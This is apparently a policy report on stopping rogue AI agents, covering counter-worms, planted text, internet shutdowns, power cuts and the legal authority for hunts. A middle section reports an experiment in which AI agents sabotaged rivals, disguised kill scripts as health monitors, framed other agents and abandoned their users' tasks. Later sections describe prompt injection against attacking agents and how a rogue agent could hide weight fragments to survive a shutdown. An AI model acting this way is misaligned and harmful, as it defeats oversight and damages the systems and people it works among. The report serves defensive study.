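Mirai, the botnet of cameras and routers, provoked two unofficial counterattacks. One was Hajime, which researchers discovered in October 2016. It guessed the same sort of default passwords as Mirai, then closed several of the network ports that Mirai and similar malware used to get in. It displayed a message in which its author claimed to be a well-meaning hacker securing systems. Researchers found no code in it for attacking websites, but owners had to trust its anonymous author, who could have sent such code at any time to every infected device, hundreds of thousands by some estimates.

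Hajime's protection was also temporary. Like Mirai, Hajime disappeared when the device restarted, which reopened the ports to the next program that guessed the password.

BrickerBot, which appeared in 2017, solved that problem by destroying the device. It logged in and overwrote the storage so that the camera or router no longer worked. Its anonymous author retired at the end of that year, claiming to have disabled more than ten million devices, but nobody has confirmed that number. A destroyed camera can't join a botnet, but its owner may replace it with one that has an equally weak password. Someone who relied on a destroyed router could be unable to make an emergency call.

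Hajime and BrickerBot probably kept Mirai off some devices, but manufacturers continued to sell insecure ones. New variants of Mirai were still infecting routers and video recorders in 2026.

### When does a counter-worm win?

In the early 2000s computer scientists began to model contests between worms with equations from the study of epidemics. One simple model covers a fixed set of machines with the same flaw, divided into three shares that add up to 1:

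- *S* is the share that is still open to both worms.
- *I* is the share infected by the harmful worm.
- *C* is the share occupied by the counter-worm.

The harmful worm spreads to open machines at a rate β. The counter-worm spreads at a rate μ and takes over open and infected machines alike. The shares change as follows:

d*S*/d*t* = −β*SI* − μ*SC*

d*I*/d*t* = β*SI* − μ*IC*

d*C*/d*t* = μ*SC* + μ*IC*

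In the middle line, β*SI* stands for new infections and μ*IC* for machines that the counter-worm cleans. The infection shrinks when μ*C* exceeds β*S*. If both worms spread equally fast, this happens once the counter-worm holds more machines than remain open to infection.

The counter-worm always wins eventually in this model, because the harmful worm can't take a machine back. What matters is how many machines the harmful worm gets first. For equal speeds, this depends on *k*, the number of harmful copies for each counter-worm copy at the time of release, when both are still rare. Solving the equations gives a peak infected share of

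(√(1 + *k*) − 1) / (√(1 + *k*) + 1).

A counter-worm that can protect open machines but can't clean infected ones does much worse, because the harmful worm permanently stays on *k*/(1 + *k*) of the machines.

| Harmful copies per counter-worm copy at release | Peak share infected if the counter-worm can clean | Final share infected if it can only protect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 50% |
| 10 | 54% | 91% |
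| 100 | 82% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 99.9% |

A replicator that starts as one copy and doubles every three days has about 1,000 copies after a month. If defenders then release a single copy of an equally fast counter-worm, the replicator will occupy 94% of the vulnerable machines before it declines. If they release 1,000 copies at once, the peak falls to 17%. Vermeer's data centres could help defenders do this by letting them start from many machines. A faster counter-worm would also help. In a population of a million machines with 1,000 harmful copies, a single counter-worm copy that spread twice as fast as the replicator would hold the peak to 25%.

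The result changes if the harmful worm can retake machines from the counter-worm. Suppose it does so at a rate ν. Once no open machines are left, the infected share changes at a rate of −(μ − ν)*IC*, so the counter-worm wins only if μ is greater than ν. A capable rogue agent could lower μ by repairing the flaw that the counter-worm exploits, as many worms already do to keep rivals out. Vermeer notes that digital vermin would fail if the rogue AI had protected its machines in this way.

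The equations also leave out the damage Welchia did. They don't account for overloaded networks, machines that crash during cleaning, or harmless programs that the counter-worm mistakes for its target.

### Agents that took each other for saboteurs

An AI hunter might avoid some of those mistakes by thinking about what it finds. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment that suggests what can go wrong. Researchers put three copies of the same Claude model on separate virtual machines and told each to rewrite a Python program on a fourth machine, one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. None knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

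All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's user accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly searched for and killed rival processes. Some released self-replicating malware. An Opus 4.6 agent working in Rust planned to make its program identify itself as the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring script would leave it alone. An Opus 4.8 agent disguised its killing script as a system health monitor. Agents also planted malicious code that appeared to belong to another agent.

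Anthropic sorted the episodes into four groups by how they ended. In some, one agent won by force, usually by locking the others out of the machine. In others, all but one agent gave up. In a third group, all three agreed to a truce, and in the rest they had reached no settlement after four hours.

Most episodes with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or did not end. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models reached a settlement within two hours, and 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Agents that made peace often apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to decide. Some Mythos 5 agents held a speed contest between the three languages instead. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents gave up the tasks their users had set.

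The agents were right that somebody was undoing their work and killing their programs, but they misjudged the reason. Each rival was a legitimate agent following its own instructions. Once an agent retaliated, the others had more reason to treat it as an enemy. A hunter that judged software by such behaviour could make the same mistake. Two governments' hunters might even attack each other if neither knew about the other, since each would detect an unknown program breaking into computers and destroying what it found.

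Because agents can disguise themselves, a hunter that relied on a program's name, or on what the program reported about itself, could miss its target and destroy something harmless.

However, the experiment doesn't measure how often an AI hunter would choose the wrong target, because no agent had orders to hunt anything or a description of a proper target. The researchers also made conflict almost certain by giving three agents incompatible tasks and administrator rights on one machine. Mythos 5's results suggest that better models may handle such conflicts far more sensibly. But in some of its episodes, an agent ended the conflict by force before reversing this. It could restore a colleague's access, but a hunter couldn't restore an agent after erasing its only memory.

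In another Anthropic test, an agent made decisions based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still made about 85% of its decisions correctly, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. A rogue agent could exploit this by sending a team of AI hunters false reports about innocent software.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices. In an early test, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of a software project the same name. A thousand hunters running on one model might therefore all misjudge the same harmless program. They could also overload a network, as Welchia did. When Anthropic had agents share a system with limited capacity, they flooded it with requests, making 2.4 million in one run to get 117 jobs accepted.

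### Text that makes an attacking agent stop

Defenders can also try to stop an agent without entering its machine, by hiding instructions in the web pages and server replies it reads. Criminals use the same method to hijack agents.

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presents a tool of this kind called Mantis. It sets up decoy services with deliberate weaknesses and adds hidden text to its replies only after an agent exploits one. The text either traps the agent in an endless series of pointless steps or gets it to open its own machine to the defender. Mantis succeeded more than 95% of the time against agents running on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

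*Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) tested ways to stop attacks by AI agents, trying each three times on three models. A hidden command worked all nine times, but a text warning the agents that their behaviour was malicious stopped only one of the nine attacks. When the researchers told the agents in advance to expect such tricks, GPT-4o ignored the hidden command every time, while the other two models still obeyed it.

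Those models are old, and developers have since trained newer ones to resist planted text. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) tested five more recent models on 43 hidden instructions that people had left on GitHub. Four never carried one out, and the fifth, a small, fast model, did so in about one case in five. These were attacks on legitimate agents, but the models would resist a defender's text in the same way. Two Claude models often gave no answer, in 16 and 22 of the 43 runs. That would suit a defender who only wanted the agent to stop, though some of the refusals continued after the researchers had removed the hidden text.

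In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2025) report the broadest test. They gave web agents 550 harmful requests, such as collecting personal data or looking for weaknesses in a website. The second page each agent visited contained one of four texts meant to stop it. They also gave 250 harmless tasks to GPT-5.2 to see how the texts affected legitimate agents.

| Planted text | Malicious runs halted | Harmless tasks completed |
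|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79% |
| Text refined by trial and error on several models | 47% | 22% |
| Handwritten command to stop | 46% | 1% |
| Warning that cites computer-crime laws | 23% | 2% |
| Character string optimised on another model | 4% | 48% |

The percentages for malicious runs are averages across models and types of agent. They include only agents that stopped as soon as they read the text, and exclude runs in which the model had already refused the request. The refined text was the best compromise, but it still kept harmless agents from finishing almost three quarters of the tasks they would otherwise have completed. A website that put it on every page would stop customers' shopping agents as well as criminals' agents.

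Average success also varied between models, from 46% for GPT-5.2 to 9% for Gemma 4. An operator could weaken the texts just by telling the agent to ignore them, which cut the refined text's success to about 16%. The legal warning had almost no effect on a model stripped of its safety training. The texts would probably do worse in real use, because Lee and colleagues made sure every agent saw them.

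Careful placement might spare more harmless agents. Lee and colleagues suggest using the texts only on sensitive pages, such as those for payments or bulk downloads. Mantis is more selective, because a harmless agent has little reason to break into a decoy. But an attacker may never touch the decoy, or may attack the real system as well.

Decoys can also mislead an agent with false information alone, without hidden commands. *AgentTrap* (2026) describes a decoy that adjusts its false replies to what the attacking agent has just done. Eight attacking agents faced a website with a real security flaw and a separate decoy. The decoy reduced their success rate against the real flaw from 95.8% to 79.2%. A defender who knew about the flaw would have done better to repair it. *Optional Traps* (2026) points out that few studies compare a system that has decoys with an equally well-secured one that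 doesn't, so it is hard to tell how much the decoys add.

Even when planted text works, it usually ends only the current task, and a timer or an operator can start the agent again. A defender who used Mantis to enter the attacker's machine could do more than end the task, but the machine might belong to someone the agent had hacked. Attackers can also use planted text to hijack defensive agents. *Say Shibboleth*, the 2026 paper on decoys, cites a study in which a malicious web server took over an AI agent built for security testing.

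### Can well-behaved AIs police harmful ones?

Even if developers overcame these problems and built capable, trustworthy hunters, harmful AIs might still have an advantage. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in 2022 that well-behaved AIs might fail to protect the world from harmful ones. Destroying things is often easier than protecting them, and a harmful AI can lie, steal and break laws when that helps. People would expect a well-behaved AI to respect laws and ask permission before taking drastic action, and they might not trust it enough to give that permission in time.

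otto.barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, develop the legal side of this argument. A harmful AI could spread to any server it could hack and pay people with money from stolen accounts. The owners of a defensive AI would be liable for such acts, so they would have to keep it within the law. If a harmful AI gained power through persuasion without committing a crime, the defenders might have no lawful reason to stop it at all. Governments could relax the rules for defensive AI, but otto.barten and Martin warn that this could create new dangers.

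They also explain why several layers of defence may not be enough. The layers can cover each other's gaps only if an attacker has to get through all of them. If success in one area, such as control of a weapon of mass destruction, is enough for a takeover, strong defences elsewhere won't help. In *If we solve alignment do we die anyway*, Seth Herd expects the number of AIs that can improve themselves to keep growing unless somebody prevents it, even if developers know how to make them obey. Defenders would then have to deal with every one that someone used for harm.

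Defenders also have advantages, including money, staff, public trust and cooperation with the authorities, according to otto.barten and Martin. These can matter more than hacking skill. The PlugX operation, for example, depended on court warrants and police control of a server. A rogue agent would have to deceive or blackmail people to get comparable help.

Another reply is to rely less on hunting. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* favours making infrastructure strong enough to withstand a harmful AI. This would also protect against a capable AI that obeyed a criminal or a hostile state, and nobody would need to decide which agents are rogue. But it would take years, and the millions of old devices that nobody updates would remain vulnerable.

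*Environments for killing AIs* proposes that several AIs agree to limit how fast they improve themselves and jointly attack any member that breaks the agreement. Its author accepts that killing a rogue AI may be impossible on today's internet and wants to change the environment to make it possible. A group would have more power than a single hunter, but its members would need reliable evidence of who had broken the agreement. Otherwise they could end up like the agents in Anthropic's experiment, who were each convinced that the others were the saboteurs.

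Byrnes's argument is strongest for an AI that could cause a catastrophe before anyone stopped it. It is weaker for a few thousand slow copies on TV boxes, because defenders could make some mistakes and try again. They could also start on networks where they have permission. A company can run a hunter on its own network, test it on spare machines first and restore from a backup anything it deletes by mistake. But a replicator could spread to the next network, where the company's hunter would not be allowed to follow.

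## Would cutting off the internet or destroying hardware work instead?

Cutting off the internet or destroying hardware probably wouldn't work if the agent has already spread around the world. A global internet shutdown would slow the agent down without removing it, and nobody could be sure of destroying the right hardware. Such measures are appealing because they don't depend on detecting the agent. Cutting every machine's connection or power would also affect the machines that hunters would have missed. Smaller cut-offs are more promising, especially if somebody has already prepared and tested them.

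Vermeer told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". The RAND paper on hunter/killer AI is partly an attempt to work out what a global shutdown or a nuclear pulse would require. It covers only measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, so its conclusions don't apply to cutting the power to one building.

### Withdrawing routes

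The internet consists of many thousands of networks run by different organisations. Each one uses the Border Gateway Protocol to announce to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass the announcement on. If a network withdraws its announcements, traffic for those addresses no longer has a route, even though the cables and computers still work.

Stopping nearly all internet traffic would require the largest backbone networks, called Tier 1 providers, to withdraw their routes at almost the same moment. These companies own infrastructure in many countries and reach the whole internet through agreements with each other, so any that stayed open could keep carrying traffic. There is no published list of them, and most are probably based outside the United States. If the US government forced only the American ones to withdraw their routes, it might cut the country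 off from the rest of the world and leave copies of the agent on both sides. Monitoring systems would also detect the missing routes and might restore them automatically.

Some networks use cryptographic certificates to check route announcements, and the system depends on five regional registries. Anyone who controlled the registries' keys could make those networks reject genuine routes. But few networks use the certificates. Vermeer cites a 2022 survey of organisations in a routing-security programme, in which only 15% had reviewed or tested them.

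Vermeer's main doubt about the plan is that a highly capable AI might build new routes through smaller networks it controlled. This would be much harder for a replicator running on TV boxes, because it would have to take over other people's network equipment.

A government can cut off nearly all internet access within its own borders. Iran did this at the end of February 2026, cutting off more than 99% of the country, according to The National (2026), and the near-total disruption lasted 88 days. Cloudflare (2026) found that most Iranian addresses stayed in the global routing tables while the traffic disappeared, which suggests that the authorities filtered connections or allowed only approved ones, rather than withdrawing the main routes. A controlled domestic network kept running, so copies of an agent inside Iran would have lost most contact with the outside world but might still have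 reached each other.

### Shutting down the name system

The domain name system translates names, such as a shop's web address, into the numeric addresses computers use to find each other. Its starting point is 13 root servers, which twelve organisations run through nearly 2,000 machines around the world. Nine of the organisations have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer considers targeting this system the more manageable way to shut down the internet.

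Even if all 12 root server operators cooperated, little would happen at first, because many other servers keep copies of recent answers. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day. Network administrators could delay the failures further by using saved copies of the root servers' file.

An agent could avoid the problem by storing numeric addresses. A list of 10,000 common four-byte addresses takes up 40 kilobytes, so every copy of a replicator could carry the addresses of all the others. Some would go out of date, since internet providers often change the addresses of household connections. But a café owner who wanted to order coffee would have no such list, so the measure would do more harm to ordinary users than to a capable agent.

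### Disconnecting exchanges and cables

Physical disconnection would be harder for an agent to get around. Networks pass traffic to one another in buildings called internet exchange points, and undersea cables carry more than 99% of the traffic between continents. Vermeer counts more than 1,500 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned cables. Disconnecting all the exchanges would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites.

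Vermeer estimates that defenders could disrupt a large majority of internet traffic by disabling the top 10 to 20 exchanges and some key groups of cables. The rest could still travel over satellites, connections within countries and private cables built by large technology companies. The internet would become much slower, and some regions might lose their connection altogether.

A slower internet might not slow a replicator much. At one megabit per second, a five-gigabyte model would take about 11 hours to copy, which would add only about 15% to the 71 hours in Anthropic's fastest estimate for the Gemma model. The lower speed would barely affect a worm made of text. It would disrupt video calls and online backups far more.

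### Nuclear explosions in space

The most extreme proposal is to destroy the hardware with electromagnetic pulses. A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces a pulse that causes sudden high voltages in wires and can ruin the electronics attached to them. At the pulse's peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a wire one centimetre long would pick up 500 volts.

Each explosion would produce a pulse near that strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land. Covering a tenth of it would therefore take

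15,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 explosions.

They could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one, and nobody knows how long.

It is also unclear how many computers the pulses would destroy. A windowless building with metal walls reduces the field to about a tenth, which would leave 50 volts in the one-centimetre wire. Large data centres may have similar protection. Long wires pick up more energy than short ones, so a pulse could damage the electricity grid more than the servers. It might then cut power to the area's hospitals and to an agent's computers, but leave the computers intact. Whether a device is switched on also affects the damage, so a backup on an unplugged drive might well survive.

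Other nuclear powers could not quickly tell such an attack from the start of a nuclear war, and might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable. If the authorities knew which data centres to hit, they could cut their power instead.

### When the connection comes back

Even a perfect internet shutdown would leave every copy of the agent on its machine. If the agent had 10,000 copies when a month-long shutdown began and nobody removed any, it would resume spreading from 10,000 when the connection returned.

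Defenders could use the month to clean infected machines, but they would have to do it without the internet. They normally send out patches online, and internet providers find infected customers by looking at their traffic. Vermeer stresses that a shutdown only contains the AI, and that people would have to organise other ways to eradicate it.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) warns that lifting the restrictions before neutralising the AI would put everyone back where they started. An agent could prepare for this by hiding pieces of its weights on many household devices, along with a small program that would monitor the news and reassemble the agent when reports suggested the restrictions were ending. The surest remedy would be to keep some restrictions permanently or replace the affected networks and computers, but Gruetzemacher thinks either step is unlikely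 unless the disaster had already threatened humanity's survival.

The harm would also be far greater than from targeted removal. The PlugX operation affected only infected computers. IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* cites an estimate that Iran's shutdown cost its economy about $40 million a day, or some $3.5 billion over 88 days, even though it covered only one country and left a domestic network running. Two days after the connection began to return, international traffic was still at only about 60% of its level before the shutdown during the January protests, according to Filterwatch's *Network Monitoring May 2026* (2026).

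Gruetzemacher proposes that the damage from an incident should be roughly as large as the damage from the response before anyone uses it, and sorts the responses into three classes:

| Class | Examples | Likely harm from the response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Isolating particular systems, up to one data centre | Mostly local |
| 1 | Shutting down cloud regions, cutting networks, disabling robots | Severe economic damage, possibly a collapse of supply chains |
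| 2 | Shutting down electricity and industrial production | Loss of food, water and medical care, likely affecting billions |

By this standard, a few thousand slow copies committing fraud from TV boxes would not justify a national internet shutdown. An AI that was about to kill millions of people might, but officials would have to be very sure of the danger, and they might have only hours to decide.

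### Cutting power to one data centre

People who rehearsed such a crisis also wanted smaller measures. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which current and former officials and analysts played the US president's security advisers. They faced a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and later learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. In all four exercises, players questioned whether the country could shut down such systems on a large scale. They wanted to switch off particular systems and asked for a list of what to unplug first.

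To make such a list, someone would have to know where the agent was or what it was likely to attack. Smaller shutdowns therefore depend more on detection, which a global shutdown was supposed to make unnecessary.

If investigators trace an agent to one data centre, cutting the power is technically possible. A Texas law signed in June 2025 lets the state's grid operator disconnect data centres remotely in an emergency, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*. The law applies to data centres that use at least 75 megawatts. In July 2026 regulators ordered one data centre to be able to drop its whole load within 30 minutes, if necessary with a physical circuit breaker, Utility Dive reports. Palisade's agent needed longer than that to copy itself to another machine, but the 30 minutes start only when somebody gives the order.

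Texas made these rules to prevent blackouts, so they would need changes for use against an agent. They would also have to cover a data centre's own generators, which could keep the agent running after grid power is cut. Hackers could target a remote switch. Gruetzemacher suggests physical controls that nobody can bypass through a computer, with two people needed to turn the power back on.

Cutting power to a data center would stop every other customer's work there, so suspending the agent's server is better if the cloud company can do it. A power cut would make more sense if the agent had taken over the company's control software, because staff could no longer rely on that software to suspend the server.

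### Disconnecting essential services in advance

A power station or waterworks can protect itself from an agent without finding it by cutting its own connections to the outside. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) asks operators of essential services to be able to run their vital systems in isolation for three months. A more detailed guide, the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), written with international partners, gives the example of a fictional electricity company that disconnects in five steps:

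1. It stops employees at home from reaching the systems that control the grid.
2. It stops remote access from computers on its own premises.
3. It cuts all links between its office network and the control systems.
4. It cuts less important links to other control systems, including those of other companies.
5. It isolates the control systems completely.

The company decides beforehand what would trigger each step. It can take the first steps on suspicion alone, since a false alarm would cause it little more than inconvenience.

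Disconnection can fail in unexpected ways because control systems may depend on the office network for passwords, backups or the correct time. The guide therefore recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems together and keeping a printed copy of the plan. Isolated computers also miss security updates, and staff have to carry data in on USB sticks or other media that may be infected.

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue for similar preparations because they doubt that anyone could eradicate a well-designed military agent. They describe a future weapon that plans and carries out cyberattacks by itself, with several copies of each piece of its model stored on machines around the world. If defenders seized some of the machines or cut a cable, the remaining machines could replace the missing pieces.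 They acknowledge that slow connections would hamper such an agent, and they knew of no fully autonomous one in use. But governments have a motive to build one, and it would probably target electricity, water and fuel.

They recommend dividing networks into separate sections, so that an agent in a waterworks can't move on to the power grid. Operators should also keep manual controls, paper or other non-digital copies of critical records, and ways to communicate without computers. Much of this is old advice that operators have neglected because it costs money and they trust their existing defences.

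Another benefit, according to Gruetzemacher, is that leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown when they really need one if people can still get food, water and medical care during it. Gruetzemacher also hopes this would deter an AI from attempting a takeover, but that is much more speculative because nobody knows how such an AI would weigh its chances.

Isolation works best if the agent is still outside the network, but the US cybersecurity agency CISA tells operators to assume that attackers may already have some access to their control networks, according to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*. Once the operator disconnects, an agent whose model runs outside the network loses access to it and can only run its existing scripts. An agent whose model runs on a machine inside the network could carry on, so the operator would need staff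 who can run the equipment by hand while others rebuild the computers from clean copies.

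## Who could lawfully order and carry out a hunt?

Nobody has clear legal authority to hunt an AI agent across the whole internet. A website can block the agent, a provider can close its account, and police can remove it from hijacked machines in their own country if a court agrees. A company that enters a stranger's machine usually commits a crime, even if it only wants to remove an attacker. Some governments are widening these powers, but mostly to deal with human criminals and hostile states, and a rogue agent may not be controlled by either.

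| Actor | What it may do | Usual legal basis | Where its power ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website owner | Block the agent | Control of its own servers, terms of use | Its own servers |
| Model or hosting company | Suspend an account or server | Contract with the customer | Its own service |
| Police | Enter machines and delete malware | A warrant or a special law | Usually the national border |
| Other private party | Enter a machine if its owner agrees | The owner's consent | Any machine without that consent |

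### Amazon against Perplexity

The owner of a website needs nobody's permission to defend it. Companies can lawfully monitor and block malicious traffic on their own networks, according to Lawfare, a legal publication. But an agent can get around a block, and the owner may then want a court order to keep it out. Amazon has been seeking one against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user.

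In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law. The Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and it lets some victims sue. According to the complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it.

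In March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction that temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that Amazon's refusal was decisive for that court, even if customers had let the assistant into their accounts. An appeals court lifted the injunction on 4 August, mainly because of how the assistant works. It sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions, but only the browser contacts Amazon, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the judges held that the assistant was "a tool, not a person". In their view, the user, rather than Perplexity, had accessed Amazon.

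The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to prosecution. Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes a brief in which civil-liberties groups warned that the interpretation would discourage public-interest journalism and research. However, the law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, points out that website owners need to turn visitors away to fend off attacks, though he expects them to claim more power than they need.

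The ruling is narrow. A court might treat an assistant differently if its developer's servers contacted Amazon directly, and Amazon can still enforce its terms of use as a contract. LinkedIn lost a CFAA argument against hiQ, a company that copied public profiles, but a court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

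Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. On 1 December, more than a year after the case began, a district judge dismissed some of the new claims but allowed those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

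Amazon has blocked Muse, Meta's assistant, without waiting for a court, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from Muse (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' passwords, while Meta says the agent can't see them. Neither dispute is about an agent trying to harm anyone. Lawsuits are not a practical way to stop thousands of hostile agents if a company as rich as Amazon needs years of litigation to exclude one legitimate product.

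### What a provider can do under its contract

A model or hosting company can act much faster. Its terms of service normally let it suspend a customer who breaks the rules, so it needs no warrant. Anthropic used this power when it banned the 832 accounts mentioned earlier. But a wrongly suspended customer may have little protection beyond the contract. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act at least requires hosting companies to give reasons when they suspend someone over illegal or forbidden content.

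Governments can also make a provider act. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe a US export-control directive, in force in July 2026, that required Anthropic to suspend access to two models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. In practice this disabled the models for every customer. A similar order could stop a rogue agent that depended on one of those models, but it would also stop the café's agent. It would not affect agents running on downloaded weights.

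Csernatoni and Pawlak find Europe poorly prepared for such decisions. They want EU rules to specify the legal authority under which officials could cut hostile actors off from computing, hosting and financial services. The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents, and it excludes systems used only for military or national-security purposes. Other EU rules focus on certifying products and securing suppliers, and give officials little guidance when an approved agent starts misbehaving. National police forces do have their own powers, as the French role in the PlugX operation showed, so Europe mainly lacks common rules.

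### Police with a warrant

Police need legal permission to enter a private computer, even to help its owner. In the United States, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure governs search warrants. Before December 2016, a judge could generally authorise searches only in the judge's own district, so police might have needed dozens of warrants for one botnet. Under the amended rule, one judge can authorise remote searches if hackers have damaged computers in five or more districts, or if someone has used technology to hide where a computer is.

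The FBI relied on Rule 41 in April 2021, after hackers had broken into thousands of Microsoft Exchange email servers and left behind web shells, small programs that let them return. Many owners removed the web shells, but hundreds remained. With a warrant from a court in Texas, FBI agents copied these as evidence and sent commands that deleted them. They didn't fix the servers' flaws or remove other malware. Rule 41 requires reasonable efforts to tell the owners, so the FBI emailed those whose addresses it could find and asked internet providers to contact the others.

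The PlugX warrants worked much the same way. Rule 41 mentions searching, seizing and copying information but not deleting it, and the government treats deletion as part of the seizure. Judges have accepted this, but they decide on warrants without hearing from the computers' owners. The FBI expects to keep using such methods. Its first public cyber strategy, summarised in Mondaq's *Declassified*, includes court-authorised remote tools for disruption when traditional techniques aren't enough.

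The five-district provision might not cover some rogue agents. It applies to investigations of violations of the CFAA's ban on damaging computers, which covers people who act knowingly or intentionally. If nobody meant the agent to break in, an owner could argue that there was no such crime to investigate. The Amazon ruling suggests that the agent itself can't be the offender, though the case concerned only a shopping assistant. A judge would probably still sign an early warrant, because investigators couldn't yet rule out a human culprit. It would be safer for Congress to say explicitly that police may remove an agent nobody controls.

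### Japan's active cyber defence law

A law Japan passed in May 2025 gives its authorities powers that depend less on finding a criminal. The government can analyse technical data, such as network addresses, in communications that cross Japan's borders, but not the content of messages. If an attack threatens serious harm, specially appointed police officers may access and disable the server behind it, even if the server is abroad. The prime minister can order the Self-Defense Forces to act against particularly sophisticated attacks from abroad. The law takes effect in stages up to 2027.

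Suppose an agent on a hijacked server in Brazil is about to attack a Japanese power company. Japan's police would normally need approval from a new independent commission before acting, and because the server is abroad, they would also have to consult the foreign minister. If there was no time for the commission to decide, they could act first and inform it afterwards. The law is better suited to a rogue agent than Rule 41 because the police wouldn't have to show that a person had intended the attack.

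But a Japanese law can't make the intrusion legal in Brazil. An expert panel that prepared the legislation pointed to necessity, a principle of international law that can excuse a breach if it is the only way to prevent a grave and imminent danger. A hunter could perhaps use this argument to stop an imminent blackout, but it would hardly cover stopping a few slow copies from committing fraud.

### Proposals to let companies strike back

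Private companies have much of the skill a hunt would need, but Lawfare warns that using it on someone else's machines could send their employees to federal prison. The CFAA has an exception for lawful police and intelligence work but none for victims. A company that used Mantis to enter an attacking agent's machine could therefore break the law.

On 12 August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum setting up a programme in which vetted companies could break into the systems of foreign criminal groups, spy on them and disrupt or destroy them. Earlier that year, however, a White House official had assured Europeans that bringing in the private sector "does not mean hack back", according to The Record. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) says officials from the Justice and Homeland Security departments are in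 charge of the programme. The Record reports that they must approve each operation in writing, and may not approve any that would cause deaths or amount to a use of force under international law.

The programme is closer to government contracting than to a general right to strike back. The memorandum doesn't change the anti-hacking laws, and each company needs a government contract (KMUW, *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals*, 2026). The detailed rules were due in mid-October, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *White House Authorizes Private Sector to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations*. On 21 October, *Immunity May Not Protect Gov't-Backed Cyber Operators* (Weinstein, Podair and Saini, 2026) still warned companies about their legal exposure.

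Some members of Congress want to go further and revive letters of marque, the licences that once let private ships attack a country's enemies. Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill to do this in August 2025, but Congress had not acted on it by the following March (Bloomberg Government, *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits*). Under a later bill by Senator Mike Lee, "digital privateers" would seize the assets of criminals and foreign adversaries and share the proceeds with the government (Office of Senator Mike Lee, *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks*). In July 2026, a Senate committee also approved a pilot for private-sector hacking (Waterman, 2026, *American Hackers-for-Hire Proposal Sparks Heavy Criticism*).

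These proposals would suit agents run by criminals better than rogue agents. The August programme targets foreign criminal organisations, so an agent that had escaped from an American laboratory would seem to fall outside it. Privateers paid from seized assets would have little reason to remove agents from TV boxes that held nothing worth seizing. They would also be tempted to look for targets wherever there was money.

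The security executive Chris Wysopal fears that a company could take down a hospital's servers by mistake, according to Latina Lista's *New Trump Memo Would Let Private Companies Launch Cyberattacks on Foreign Criminals* (2026). In the same article, Paul Rosenzweig, a former homeland security official, says that operations abroad will almost certainly break local law. Written approval from Washington may protect a company's employees at home, but another country could still arrest them if they travelled there.

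### One agent in thirty-one countries

Suppose someone rents a server in the Netherlands and runs an agent on it. The agent controls small programs on hijacked devices in thirty other countries and uses them to attack a hospital in Germany. A lawful response might go like this:

1. German police trace the attack to the Dutch server. Since August 2026, EU rules have let prosecutors order customer data directly from providers in most other member states, normally within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. If the server were outside the EU, a formal request could take months, though police might get the data preserved more quickly.
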